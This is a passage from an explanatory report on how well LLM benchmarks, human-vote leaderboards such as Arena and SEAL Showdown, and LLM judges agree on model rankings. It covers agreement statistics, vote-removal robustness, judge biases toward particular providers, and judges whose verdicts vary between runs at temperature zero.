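The square accounts for the fact that both benchmarks can misorder a pair. If each orders a pair correctly 84% of the time, they agree on only 73% of such pairs, for a tau of 0.47. With four times as many items, each is correct 98% of the time and tau rises to 0.91. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the closest pair. If two models are exactly equal, their expected contribution to tau is zero regardless of benchmark size.

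A benchmark's agreement with itself is thus a useful baseline for judging its agreement with others. Qian and colleagues drew repeated random samples of about 35% of the questions in their benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The average tau was 0.76 in mathematics, 0.73 in general reasoning, and 0.58 in knowledge and understanding, no higher than most of the taus between different full benchmarks. The comparison is not exact because full benchmarks are less noisy than shortened ones, but it suggests that sampling noise could explain a good part of the disagreement between benchmarks.

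### A standard procedure for measuring agreement

The choice of statistic has a more predictable effect. Across pairs of benchmarks, Perlitz and colleagues found that the Pearson correlation of scores was roughly 0.86 × tau + 0.21. At a tau of 0.7, Pearson would be about 0.81, so a benchmark would fail a 0.8 threshold for "high agreement" on tau but pass it on Pearson. Perlitz and colleagues cite an earlier study that applied this threshold to both rank and score correlations.

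The BenchBench software package provides a standard procedure for measuring how well benchmarks agree. Researchers average the models' win rates over several suitable reference benchmarks. They use at least ten models drawn at random from the whole range, and also report agreement for smaller groups of models that are close together in the ranking. They then compare the result with how well other benchmarks agree with the same reference. A benchmark passes if its agreement is no more than one standard deviation below the average for those other benchmarks.

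When the reference, models and statistic were chosen arbitrarily, the standard deviation of measured agreement was 0.31. Averaging the references reduced it to 0.23, and so did the new way of choosing and interpreting the statistic. Selecting models better reduced it to 0.20. Together, the changes reduced it to 0.10.

These figures show that the procedure gives more repeatable answers, but not that the answers are correct. Averaging references removes their individual peculiarities but keeps any bias they share. An average of MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, for example, would still reflect the preferences of GPT-4 models, which judge all three. The pass mark is also relative, so if agreement scores follow a bell curve, about 84% of benchmarks will pass even when nearly all agree poorly with the reference.

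### Arena-Hard's 89.1% and 98.6%

Arena-Hard's reported agreement rose from 89.1% to 98.6% within six months, mainly because its developers changed the comparison. The first figure comes from *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the April 2024 announcement by LMSYS, the group behind Arena. LMSYS compared 20 leading models, using Arena's English-language ranking of 13 April as the reference.

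LMSYS reported two new statistics. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, whether or not the benchmark ranks them correctly. Agreement counts only the pairs that Arena separates. A benchmark gets 1 point if it also separates the pair and ranks it in Arena's order, −1 if it separates the pair in the reverse order, and 0 if its own intervals overlap. The agreement score is the average of these points, so 89.1% is neither a correlation nor the share of pairs ranked in the same order.

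| April 2024 figures | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with Arena | 89.1% | 81.2% | 26.1% |
| Spearman's rho | 0.941 | 0.908 | 0.913 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

LMSYS distrusts Spearman's rho because it ignores how uncertain a benchmark's scores are, as MT-Bench shows. MT-Bench's rho is about as high as AlpacaEval's, but its confidence intervals are so wide that slightly different questions could change most of its ranking.

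The agreement score has the opposite weakness of making an uncertain benchmark look wrong. Twenty models make 190 pairs. MT-Bench separates 43 of them, and Arena separates 85.8%, or about 163. Even if MT-Bench put all 43 pairs in the same order as Arena, its agreement would be only about 26%, which is what LMSYS reports. MT-Bench therefore seems to have ordered almost all the pairs it separated the same way as Arena, but it had too few questions to separate more.

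The Brier score measures how well each benchmark predicts outcomes on Arena. LMSYS used the bootstrapped scores to estimate the probability that one model beats another, then averaged the squared difference between this probability and the Arena outcome. This penalizes confident mistakes more than uncertain ones. MT-Bench does better than AlpacaEval on this measure but worse on agreement. Arena-Hard comes first on all four statistics, so its advantage over the other two does not depend on which statistic its developers prefer.

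The later figure, 98.6%, comes from the October 2024 version of Li and colleagues' paper on Arena-Hard. They describe it as a correlation with human preference rankings, but the reference had changed to another Arena ranking, based only on votes for difficult English prompts, which resemble Arena-Hard's own. They also applied style control to both that ranking and Arena-Hard's. Style control works like AlpacaEval's length control and also adjusts for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. The last column below converts tau into the number of reversed pairs out of 190.

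| Reference ranking | Arena-Hard | Agreement | Rho | Tau | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, English | As published | 90.9% | 0.932 | 0.800 | 19 |
| Arena, hard English prompts, style control | As published | 94.4% | 0.949 | 0.853 | 14 |
| Arena, hard English prompts, style control | Style control | 98.6% | 0.986 | 0.937 | 6 |

The number of reversed pairs falls by two thirds, although the questions and the judge stay the same. The closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo and Arena's voters judge difficult answers similarly once the effect of presentation is removed. But the first row is the better guide for a developer who wants to predict a model's place in the ordinary English ranking.

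Changing the reference from Arena's English ranking to its style-controlled ranking lowered AlpacaEval's tau from 0.779 to 0.705 and raised MT-Bench's from 0.642 to 0.779. Which of these two benchmarks is closer to human preferences therefore depends on which Arena ranking is used.

The October paper also defines agreement differently. It scores a pair of models 0 if either evaluator fails to separate them, then averages over all pairs. Under that rule, no benchmark could score above 85.8%, the share of pairs that Arena's English ranking separates. The reported 90.9% must therefore come from something closer to the April definition.

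### Two votes at the top of Arena

All these comparisons treat Arena's ranking as the standard, but its order can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 2 of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model came first, and removing three swapped the models in fifth and sixth place.

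Testing the removal of every possible pair of votes would mean fitting the ranking about 1.65 billion times. Huang and colleagues instead estimate each vote's influence on the gap between two models' Bradley–Terry scores. They give each vote a weight of 1 and calculate how much the gap would change if that weight fell slightly. They then remove the votes that contribute most to the higher-scoring model's lead and refit the ranking. The search starts with the models closest in score and stops when it finds a reversal. Because the final fit is exact, every reported reversal is real, though the approximation may miss others. For a set of about 50,000 votes, the check took less than three minutes on a laptop.

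The two models were the January 2024 and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 Turbo. In both influential votes, the November version lost to a far weaker model, once to Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). Removing those votes moved the November version from second to first.

Surprising defeats have the most influence in a Bradley–Terry model. If the formula gives a model a chance p of winning and it loses, removing that vote raises its score by approximately

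p / (sum of p(1 − p) over all the model's battles)

A model's loss in a battle it had a 95% chance of winning therefore counts almost twice as much as a loss to an equally strong model.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how small the lead was. GPT-4 Turbo had about 7,400 battles in the similar set of votes that Xu and colleagues used. If p(1 − p) averaged 0.19, which corresponds to winning about three battles in four, removing two such defeats would raise its score by 0.0014, or about 0.2 points on Arena's scale. The lead can't have been much larger than that. The standard error of the score would be more than 4 points, so either version could have come first by chance.

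A near tie for first place is weak evidence about the rest of the ranking. Huang and colleagues found that reversals took fewer votes when the models' scores were closer. Their method deliberately picks the most damaging votes to remove, and removing two at random would rarely matter. In professional basketball, they found that removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Basketball results are still worth using, even if that finding casts doubt on which of the two teams was better.

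MT-Bench seemed far more robust. Putting Claude v1 ahead of GPT-4 required removing 92 of 3,355 human verdicts, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's expert voters and carefully designed questions may explain this.

The percentages are hard to compare, however, because they depend on the number of votes. Suppose one model leads another by two standard errors in direct comparisons. With 2,500 votes, the result would be 1,300 to 1,200, and removing 100 of the leader's wins, or 4% of the votes, would produce a tie. With 250,000 votes, a two-standard-error lead would be 1,000 votes, or 0.4%. By this reasoning, the difference in size between the two data sets would make the percentages differ by a factor of about four, but they differ by a factor of almost 800.

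The models probably explain most of the remaining difference. MT-Bench had only six, and its top two came from different companies, whereas Arena's top two were versions of the same model. MT-Bench's use of expert voters is a weaker explanation, because changing the leader still took 40 of 2,400 verdicts (1.67%) when an LLM judge replaced the people. On Arena prompts, it took only 9 of 49,938 LLM verdicts. Neither people nor LLM judges gave consistently more robust rankings.

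When researchers check a benchmark against Arena, swapping the two versions of GPT-4 Turbo lowers tau as much as placing Vicuna above one of them. LMSYS's agreement score avoids this problem by leaving out pairs that Arena's confidence intervals don't separate. But small changes in the votes can still alter a ranking that takes confidence intervals into account. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where one model was the sole leader by that standard but lost that status when they removed a small fraction of the votes.

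### SEAL Showdown, a second leaderboard of human votes

More votes would settle the order of closely ranked models on Arena, but only for Arena's visitors and the prompts they type. SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard that the data-labelling company Scale AI opened in September 2025, collects votes from a different group of people and in a different way.

Showdown's voters are Scale AI's own contributors, who get free access to leading models through a chat application. They can skip any vote or opt out altogether. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), they are unpaid and live in more than 100 countries, while other platforms attract mostly technology enthusiasts. Showdown's users still differ from the general public. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 89% have a college degree and the median age is 31. Age may well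 affect the ranking, since it was the largest source of disagreement among the demographic groups compared on *HUMAINE*, another leaderboard of human preferences.

Showdown's comparisons also start later in the conversation than Arena's. Users are already talking to a model they chose when the application offers a comparison between that model's next answer and another model's. Both answers are anonymous, but the chosen model may have shaped the conversation so far, so Scale AI corrects for this in its Bradley–Terry model. Most prompts are ordinary questions, small talk or requests for text. Only 12.4% concern coding and 4.0% reasoning, so models that are especially good at difficult problems have fewer chances to stand out.

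Scale AI lists only publicly available models, whereas developers have been able to test private versions on Arena. Scale AI also keeps the votes confidential to prevent developers from training on them, so outsiders can't repeat the vote-removal test.

These differences are reasons to expect a different ranking from Arena's, but they don't show how different it is. Calculating tau between the two leaderboards would require Arena scores from the same day for the same 13 model settings, since both sites keep adding votes and models. Matching models by the name "GPT-5" alone could produce a large disagreement that had nothing to do with the voters. GPT-5 Chat led Showdown in September 2025, but in November Gu (2025), writing for Scale AI, reported that users consistently ranked GPT-5 significantly lower than other models.

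Scale AI's data do allow a comparison of Showdown's own rankings under different controls. The table gives the ranks on 20 September 2025 without style control, with control for loading time only, and with control for loading time, length and formatting. As on Arena, models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Loading time only | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 |
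| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 11 | 12 |

Showdown's rankings with no controls and with all controls have a tau-b of 0.69, although both use the same people, prompts and votes. Of the 78 model pairs, 7 are reversed and 16 are tied in at least one ranking. All seven reversals involve a Gemini model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash tend to write long answers, and Showdown's users prefer longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens (word pieces) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

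Whether the adjusted ranking is better depends on its use. Someone choosing a chatbot may value long answers for the extra information, and adjusting for length removes some of the credit for that information along with any credit for padding. Loading time is a harder case. Users tended to prefer slower answers, so the adjustment lowers the scores of slow models, including the "thinking" versions of Claude, which work through a problem before they answer. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But if the extra thinking improves the answers, controlling for the wait also removes part of a real improvement. The thinking versions did beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts, but Showdown had too few of these to affect the ranking much.

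## Five judges on the same human-voted comparisons

Han and Kim gave five LLM judges the same answers that Arena's visitors had voted on, and only two of the judges came close to the voters' ranking of the models. They were testing whether a judge's errors on single comparisons cancel out over hundreds of prompts, as researchers who rank models this way expect. Two earlier large studies had seemed to support that expectation.

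### Earlier evidence that imperfect judges rank well

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) collected 1.5 million scores from 48 judges for 63 models' answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. Forty of the judges were LLMs (ten models, each asked for a verdict in four ways). The other eight were reward models, which output a single quality score for each answer. The study compared each judge's ranking of the models with Arena's ranking on difficult English prompts. The best judge was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, grading answers from "very bad" to "very good". Its ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with Arena's, which means the two rankings ordered about one pair of models in twelve differently. The tenth-best judge model reached 0.78.

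These are best-case figures, because each judge's comes from the question format and aggregation method that worked best for it, and finding that combination requires the human ranking. Averaged over all the LLM judges, tau was 0.75 when the judge scored answers from 0 to 100 and 0.74 when it used verbal grades. It was 0.71 when the judge compared each answer with a baseline model's, and 0.68 when the score was the judge's probability of saying "yes, this is a good response". By these averages, a typical judge reversed about one pair in seven. The best format also depended on the judge. GPT-4o did better at comparing answers (0.82) than at scoring them (0.77), but the reverse was true for most of the others.

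Errors distort a ranking most when they favour particular models, so Gera and colleagues also measured each judge's bias towards each model. This is the difference between the model's win rate with that judge and its win rate with voters, averaged over its opponents. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. Voters ranked the June 2023 version of GPT-4 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. The more a judge's bias varied from model to model, the worse its ranking tended to be (a correlation of −0.56).

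Many judges also exaggerated the voters' preferences. Where voters chose the stronger model 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to choose it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness, and more decisive judges tended to rank models better (a correlation of 0.55). Exaggerating a lead does not change which model is ahead, and a wider lead takes fewer prompts to detect.

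Gao and colleagues had 12 LLMs rank 18 models, keeping the question format and the aggregation fixed. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the Spearman correlation between its ranking and Arena's was 0.91 on AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.94 on Arena-Hard's. With Llama 2 7B, it was −0.13 and 0.28. Qwen2.5-72B, the best judge in *JuStRank*, reached 0.84 on Arena-Hard's prompts but only 0.49 on AlpacaEval's, where it placed eighth of the 12 judges.

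So certain judges rank models well with certain prompts and formats, but this does not show that every capable judge will. Neither study could compare judges and voters on the same answers, because the Arena data they used did not include the text of the battles.

### Two, six or fifteen reversed pairs

Han and Kim used a later Arena release that does include the text, with conversations from April to July 2025. They kept single-question battles in which the voter had chosen a winner, and selected nine models with enough battles in 33 of the 36 possible pairs. The main test used 4,000 battles, about 120 per pair.

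The five judges were three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each judge saw every battle twice, once with the answers in each order, and did not know which models had written them. An answer won if the judge chose it both times, and otherwise the battle was a tie. The judging cost about $157 in total.

Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their predictions, prompt and analysis code before they collected any verdicts for the main test. They predicted low agreement on single battles (median Cohen's kappa below 0.6) but similar rankings (median tau above 0.8).

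| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Pairs reversed, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.167 | 15 |
| Majority vote of the five | 0.27 | 0.778 | 4 |

Kappa was low for every judge, with a median of 0.22, and the median tau was only 0.667. Restricting the test to English or to non-English battles gave a similar spread.

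The kappas are low partly because the judges could declare ties and the voters in this sample never did, so every tie counts as a disagreement. If voters chose the first and second answers equally often, the kappas imply that, in battles where the judge chose a winner, Flash-Lite agreed with the voter about 70% of the time and Luna about 54%, which is little better than chance.

Flash-Lite and Haiku behaved as the optimists expected, disagreeing with many individual votes but reversing only two pairs each. The other three judges did not. The median of 0.667 is not far below the average of roughly 0.72 in *JuStRank*, where the models covered a much wider range and should have been easier to rank. The prediction failed mainly because the 0.8 threshold is close to what the best *JuStRank* judges achieved rather than the typical ones.

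Han and Kim had registered a sixth judge, an open-weight model, but dropped it after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. They say they did so for a logistical reason, that they did not open another hosting account. The omission can't have changed the outcome for rankings, because even if the sixth judge had matched the voters perfectly, the median tau of the six would have been 0.778, still below the threshold. Otherwise, dropping a judge at that stage would be a serious concern.

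More importantly, nine models are too few for tau to show what kind of errors a judge makes. Han and Kim compared each judge with a hypothetical judge that had the same tie rate and agreed with voters equally often, but disagreed with them at random. All five taus, including Luna's, were within the range that such random errors would produce 95% of the time. A judge that sides with the voter 54% of the time turns a 60–40 split among voters into about 51–49, and 120 battles are too few to distinguish that from an even split.

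### Checking one judge with another

A developer without human votes can check a judge only against another judge, preferably one from a different company because its biases may differ. Han and Kim tested this check with the three cheapest judges, one from each provider, on the 23 pairs of models for which the voters' preference was statistically significant. A judge's verdicts on a pair support a conclusion if they significantly favour one of the models, and the conclusion is right if the voters favoured the same model.

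| Source of the conclusion | Conclusions, of 23 pairs | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions were right, compared with 90% of the conclusions that two judges shared. This confirmed the preregistered prediction that replication helps, but the whole gain came from Luna. Haiku and Flash-Lite each made only one mistake, and it was the same one, so checking one judge against the other did not catch it.

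Checking Luna's conclusions against Haiku's would have helped a developer who started with Luna a lot, removing six of its seven wrong conclusions and none of the right ones. A developer who started with Haiku would have been worse off checking against Luna, because the check would have discarded 15 of Haiku's 22 right conclusions and kept its one wrong conclusion, which Luna shared.

Without human votes, the two developers both see two judges that agree on 8 of 23 pairs. They can tell from the low agreement that at least one judge is unreliable, but not which one. Agreement on nearly every pair wouldn't prove that both judges are good either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) points out that models can also agree because they share a bias or a memorized rule of thumb.

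Luna's conclusions also show, as tau could not, that it had strong and repeatable preferences that often differed from the voters'. If its disagreements with voters had been random, nearly all its win rates would have been close to 50%, and perhaps one or two of the 23 pairs would have reached significance by chance. Fourteen pairs did, and Luna was wrong on half of them.

### More verdicts from the same judge

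To find out how many verdicts a judge needs, Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles for each pair. They looked for the smallest size at which at least 95% of the samples favoured the model that voters preferred overall. The test covered the 23 pairs in which voters chose one model at least 60% of the time.

With human votes, 25 battles were enough for 15 pairs, 50 for another 7, and 100 for the last. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed 25 verdicts for 22 pairs and failed on the remaining pair at every sample size. Sonnet failed on 6 pairs, Opus on 8, and Luna on 16.

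Haiku and Flash-Lite thus needed fewer verdicts than people needed votes. This would be impossible if the two judges reproduced the votes with added random errors. Haiku agreed with the voter in about 69% of the battles where it chose a winner. If the other 31% were random errors, a 65–35 preference among voters would shrink to about 56–44, which would take around 200 verdicts to establish with the same reliability. A judge has to prefer one model about two thirds of the time to pass the test with 25 verdicts. Both judges were apparently decisive in Gera and colleagues' sense, and favoured the voters' preferred model more consistently than the voters did. Much of their disagreement with individual votes probably came from inconsistency among the voters.

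A judge can fail on a pair because it barely distinguishes the two models or because it tends to pick the wrong one. More verdicts would eventually resolve only the first problem. Opus seems to have had both, since in the replication test it reached 17 conclusions, two of them wrong, and none about the other six pairs. Luna reached seven wrong conclusions, which more verdicts would not fix.

Han and Kim recommend collecting a small set of human votes instead, to find out which judge fits the task. The number of votes needed depends on which judges are being compared. A rough calculation from the agreement rates suggests that about 140 human-voted battles would give a good chance of showing that Flash-Lite agrees with voters more often than Luna does. Showing that Haiku agrees with them more often than Sonnet does would take roughly ten times as many battles, although Sonnet reversed three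 times as many pairs as Haiku.

The votes should also come from the kind of prompts the developer cares about. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks and found that a judge's rank differed by up to 14 places between benchmarks.

Researchers can also use human votes to correct a judge's bias instead of choosing between judges. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that if the judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates, adding its verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

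### Preferences for particular providers' models

Han and Kim also measured which providers' models each judge favoured. For every battle with exactly one model from a given provider, they subtracted the voter's score for that model from the judge's, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. The table gives the average differences in percentage points. A positive number means the judge rated the provider's models higher than voters did.

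| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

These preferences account for much of the disagreement over the ranking. Voters put the three Claude models last, behind two models each from Google and OpenAI and one each from Alibaba and Mistral. Eighteen of the 36 pairs match a Claude model with another company's, and voters preferred the other company's model in all 18. Luna adds 24.5 points to Claude's win rate, so these pairs probably make up most of the 15 that it reversed. Opus and Sonnet also favor Claude models, but less. Each reversed six pairs, and Claude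 Opus 4's move from seventh place to fourth accounts for at least three of them.

Judges' preference for their own developer's models explains only some of this. Compared with the voters, Opus favoured Anthropic's models over the average for other providers by 17 points and Sonnet did so by 13, while Flash-Lite favoured Google's by 19. But Haiku rated Anthropic's models 14 points lower on the same measure, and Luna favoured Anthropic over OpenAI, its own developer.

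Even Flash-Lite's preference for Google may have little to do with its origin. Haiku is not a Google model, yet it overrated Google's models by nearly as much. The two judges have similar figures throughout the table, and both overrated the providers that voters ranked highest and underrated the one they ranked lowest. Decisiveness would produce much the same pattern. Gera and colleagues adjusted their bias measure for it, but Han and Kim's figures are not adjusted. The preferences of 10 to 15 points mostly widened existing gaps, which may also be why they did so little damage to these two rankings.

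Other studies give mixed support for such preferences. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine LLM judges' scores with expert human ratings of more than 5,000 answers, so it could account for real differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of related models. Gera and colleagues found that some judges favoured their own answers, but not consistently across question formats. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues identified a flaw in the usual tests of self-preference and estimated that correcting it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

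None of Han and Kim's judges wrote any of the answers, so the results apply only to related models. With one to three models per company, Han and Kim also cannot separate a preference for a company from a preference for a writing style its models share.

Opus, Sonnet and Luna come from two different companies, and all three rate Claude models higher than voters do. Whatever the cause, a developer who used only these three judges might well have taken their agreement on Claude as independent confirmation. Han and Kim tested only the three cheap judges against each other, so they don't report how often this would have happened.

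### Voters' errors and judges' errors

The three cheap judges often disagreed with the same votes. All three chose a winner in 2,351 battles, and in 15.8% of these they all chose the answer the voter had rejected. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened in only 3.5% of them.

When all three judges disagree with the voter, the cause could be biased judges or erratic voters, as with a low kappa, and one vote per battle is not enough to tell which. If 15% of voters picked an answer that nearly every other reader would consider worse, three perfect judges would all disagree with the voter in 15% of battles. Han and Kim suspect that voter noise contributes a lot, because the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion across the 23 pairs, where the noise in individual votes largely averages out. They also cite an Arena team analysis of newer battles with twelve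 judges. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Collecting several votes on each battle would show how much of the disagreement comes from voters.

A majority vote of all five judges reversed four pairs, more than Haiku or Flash-Lite did alone. Three of the five lean towards Claude models, so their shared preference can outvote the other two. But the majority vote did better than Opus, Sonnet or Luna, and a developer without human votes would not have known which judge to pick. Han and Kim changed the rule for counting ties in the majority vote after seeing the Anthropic judges' results, so this comparison deserves a little less weight than the preregistered ones.

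The study is a small preprint, and its replication result depends almost entirely on Luna, which ran with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, Luna might have agreed with voters more often, and the gain from replication might have disappeared. But the setting can't fully explain Luna's disagreement with voters, because Haiku also ran without reasoning and was one of the two judges closest to them. Han and Kim also used a single English prompt, although 37% of the battles were in other languages.

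Haiku's success does not show that it judges quality better. Opus and Sonnet, which are larger and newer, may have disagreed with voters because they gave more weight to correctness and less to presentation. Han and Kim raise this possibility but did not test it. If Opus noticed factual errors that voters missed, its ranking would match theirs less closely because it was more accurate.

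## Four judges run ten times on the same answers

Han and Kim did not repeat their main test, so they could not see how much a ranking changes when the same judge evaluates the same answers again. Ayyagari, who works at Google, measured this for four judges: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the main judge, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Ten models answered every prompt in Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench once, and each judge then evaluated these answers ten times.

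With the answers held fixed, a ranking can change if the judge gives different verdicts on another run, if a different sample of prompts favours other models, or if another judge has different preferences. The study measures all three effects on the same ten models from the Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen families. Each judge gave 50,000 verdicts on Arena-Hard alone, and the whole test cost about $5,000. To limit spending, Ayyagari stopped Sonnet 4.6's AlpacaEval run early, so that judge has results only for the other two benchmarks.

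### Verdicts that change at temperature zero

A language model normally chooses each word partly at random. At a temperature of zero it always chooses the most probable word, so a judge should give the same verdict on the same answers every time, but none of the four judges did.

Ayyagari measures this with the flip rate, the share of run pairs that give different verdicts on the same comparison. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If a judge prefers the tested model in seven runs and the baseline in three, 7 × 3 = 21 of those pairs differ, so the flip rate is 47%. The table gives the average over all comparisons. MT-Bench has no head-to-head verdicts, so its column shows how often two models' grades on a first-turn question changed order between runs, including moves into or out of a tie.

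| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

Most verdicts stayed the same across all ten runs. Gemini's verdict changed between runs on only 12.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons, but its flip rate on those was about 40%. Every judge had a flip rate between 34% and 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed, so the judges differed mainly in the number of such comparisons.

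Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, traces such changes to the way servers process requests in batches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order depends on how many requests the server is handling at once. This small difference can decide between two words that are almost equally probable, and the rest of the text may then diverge. Ayyagari's judges explained their reasoning before giving a verdict, so their text had many chances to diverge.

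To demonstrate the effect, Thinking Machines sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that kept the order of additions the same for any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

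Ayyagari did not test what caused the flips, and all four judges ran on Google's cloud platform. But OpenAI judges show similar instability, and flip rates of a few percent are common. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports flip rates of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini at temperature zero, and 13–14% for both at temperature 1. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports at least 95.5% agreement across five runs at temperature zero for each of 12 judge models.

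Haiku's flip rate of 0.13% is harder to interpret. The platform may have returned some stored verdicts instead of running the judge again, which would lower the measured rate, and Ayyagari did not disable this. In a pilot study on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, Haiku's flip rate was much higher, at 2.9%. The pilot compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with the smaller Flash-Lite, whereas the main test compared every model with Arena-Hard's baseline, which is far weaker than most of them. Verdicts probably flip less often in such one-sided comparisons. The pilot also took verdicts from free text rather than a fixed format, so the cause of the difference is uncertain, but a flip rate clearly depends on the test as well as the judge.

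### How flips affect the ranking

Flips partly cancel when a benchmark averages hundreds of verdicts. If a judge prefers a model's answer to a prompt with probability p, two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. With an average flip rate f and n prompts, and ignoring ties, the run-to-run standard error of a win rate is therefore

√(f / 2n)

For Gemini on Arena-Hard, this is √(0.0494 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The difference between two models' win rates has a standard error of about 1 point. Repeat runs should therefore rarely change the order of two models several points apart, but they can easily change it when the gap is half a point.

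The observed rankings fit this. Each judge put the same model first in all ten of its runs, and no model switched between beating the baseline and losing to it. The order of lower-ranked models varied between runs. The table shows the average Kendall's tau between two runs on Arena-Hard, and how often two runs had different models in the top three or top five, ignoring order within those groups.

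| Judge | Flip rate | Tau between runs | Top three changes | Top five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 0.96 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.98 | 0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 0.90 | 51–62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 0.92 | 0% | 53% |

The ranges reflect exact ties, which can count either way.

On Arena-Hard, a judge's flip rate explains little of how often its top set changes, although Ayyagari describes the changes as a problem of the noisier judges. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same flip rate, yet Gemini's top three never changed and Sonnet's changed in more than half of the pairs of runs. Haiku hardly ever flipped, but its top five changed in at least a third of the pairs. Its fifth and sixth models were nearly tied, and in three runs exactly tied, so one or two flips were enough to swap them. The stability of a top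 three or top five therefore depends heavily on how far the last model in it is ahead of the next one.

In a test for *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o Mini evaluated the same samples ten times. The confidence intervals for the mean scores were about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models, and *MÖVE* recommends reading its ranking as broad tiers.

### The paired bootstrap

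Rerunning a judge on the same prompts cannot show whether the ranking would hold for other prompts of the same kind. Ayyagari estimates this with a paired bootstrap, which works as follows for two neighbouring models on Arena-Hard.

1. Draw 500 prompts at random from the benchmark's 500, with replacement. Some prompts appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all.
2. Use the same drawn prompts for both models.
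3. For each drawn prompt, pick one of the judge's ten runs at random, because an ordinary leaderboard runs its judge only once.
4. Calculate both models' win rates and note which model is ahead.
5. Repeat these steps 20,000 times and count how often the higher-ranked model stays ahead.

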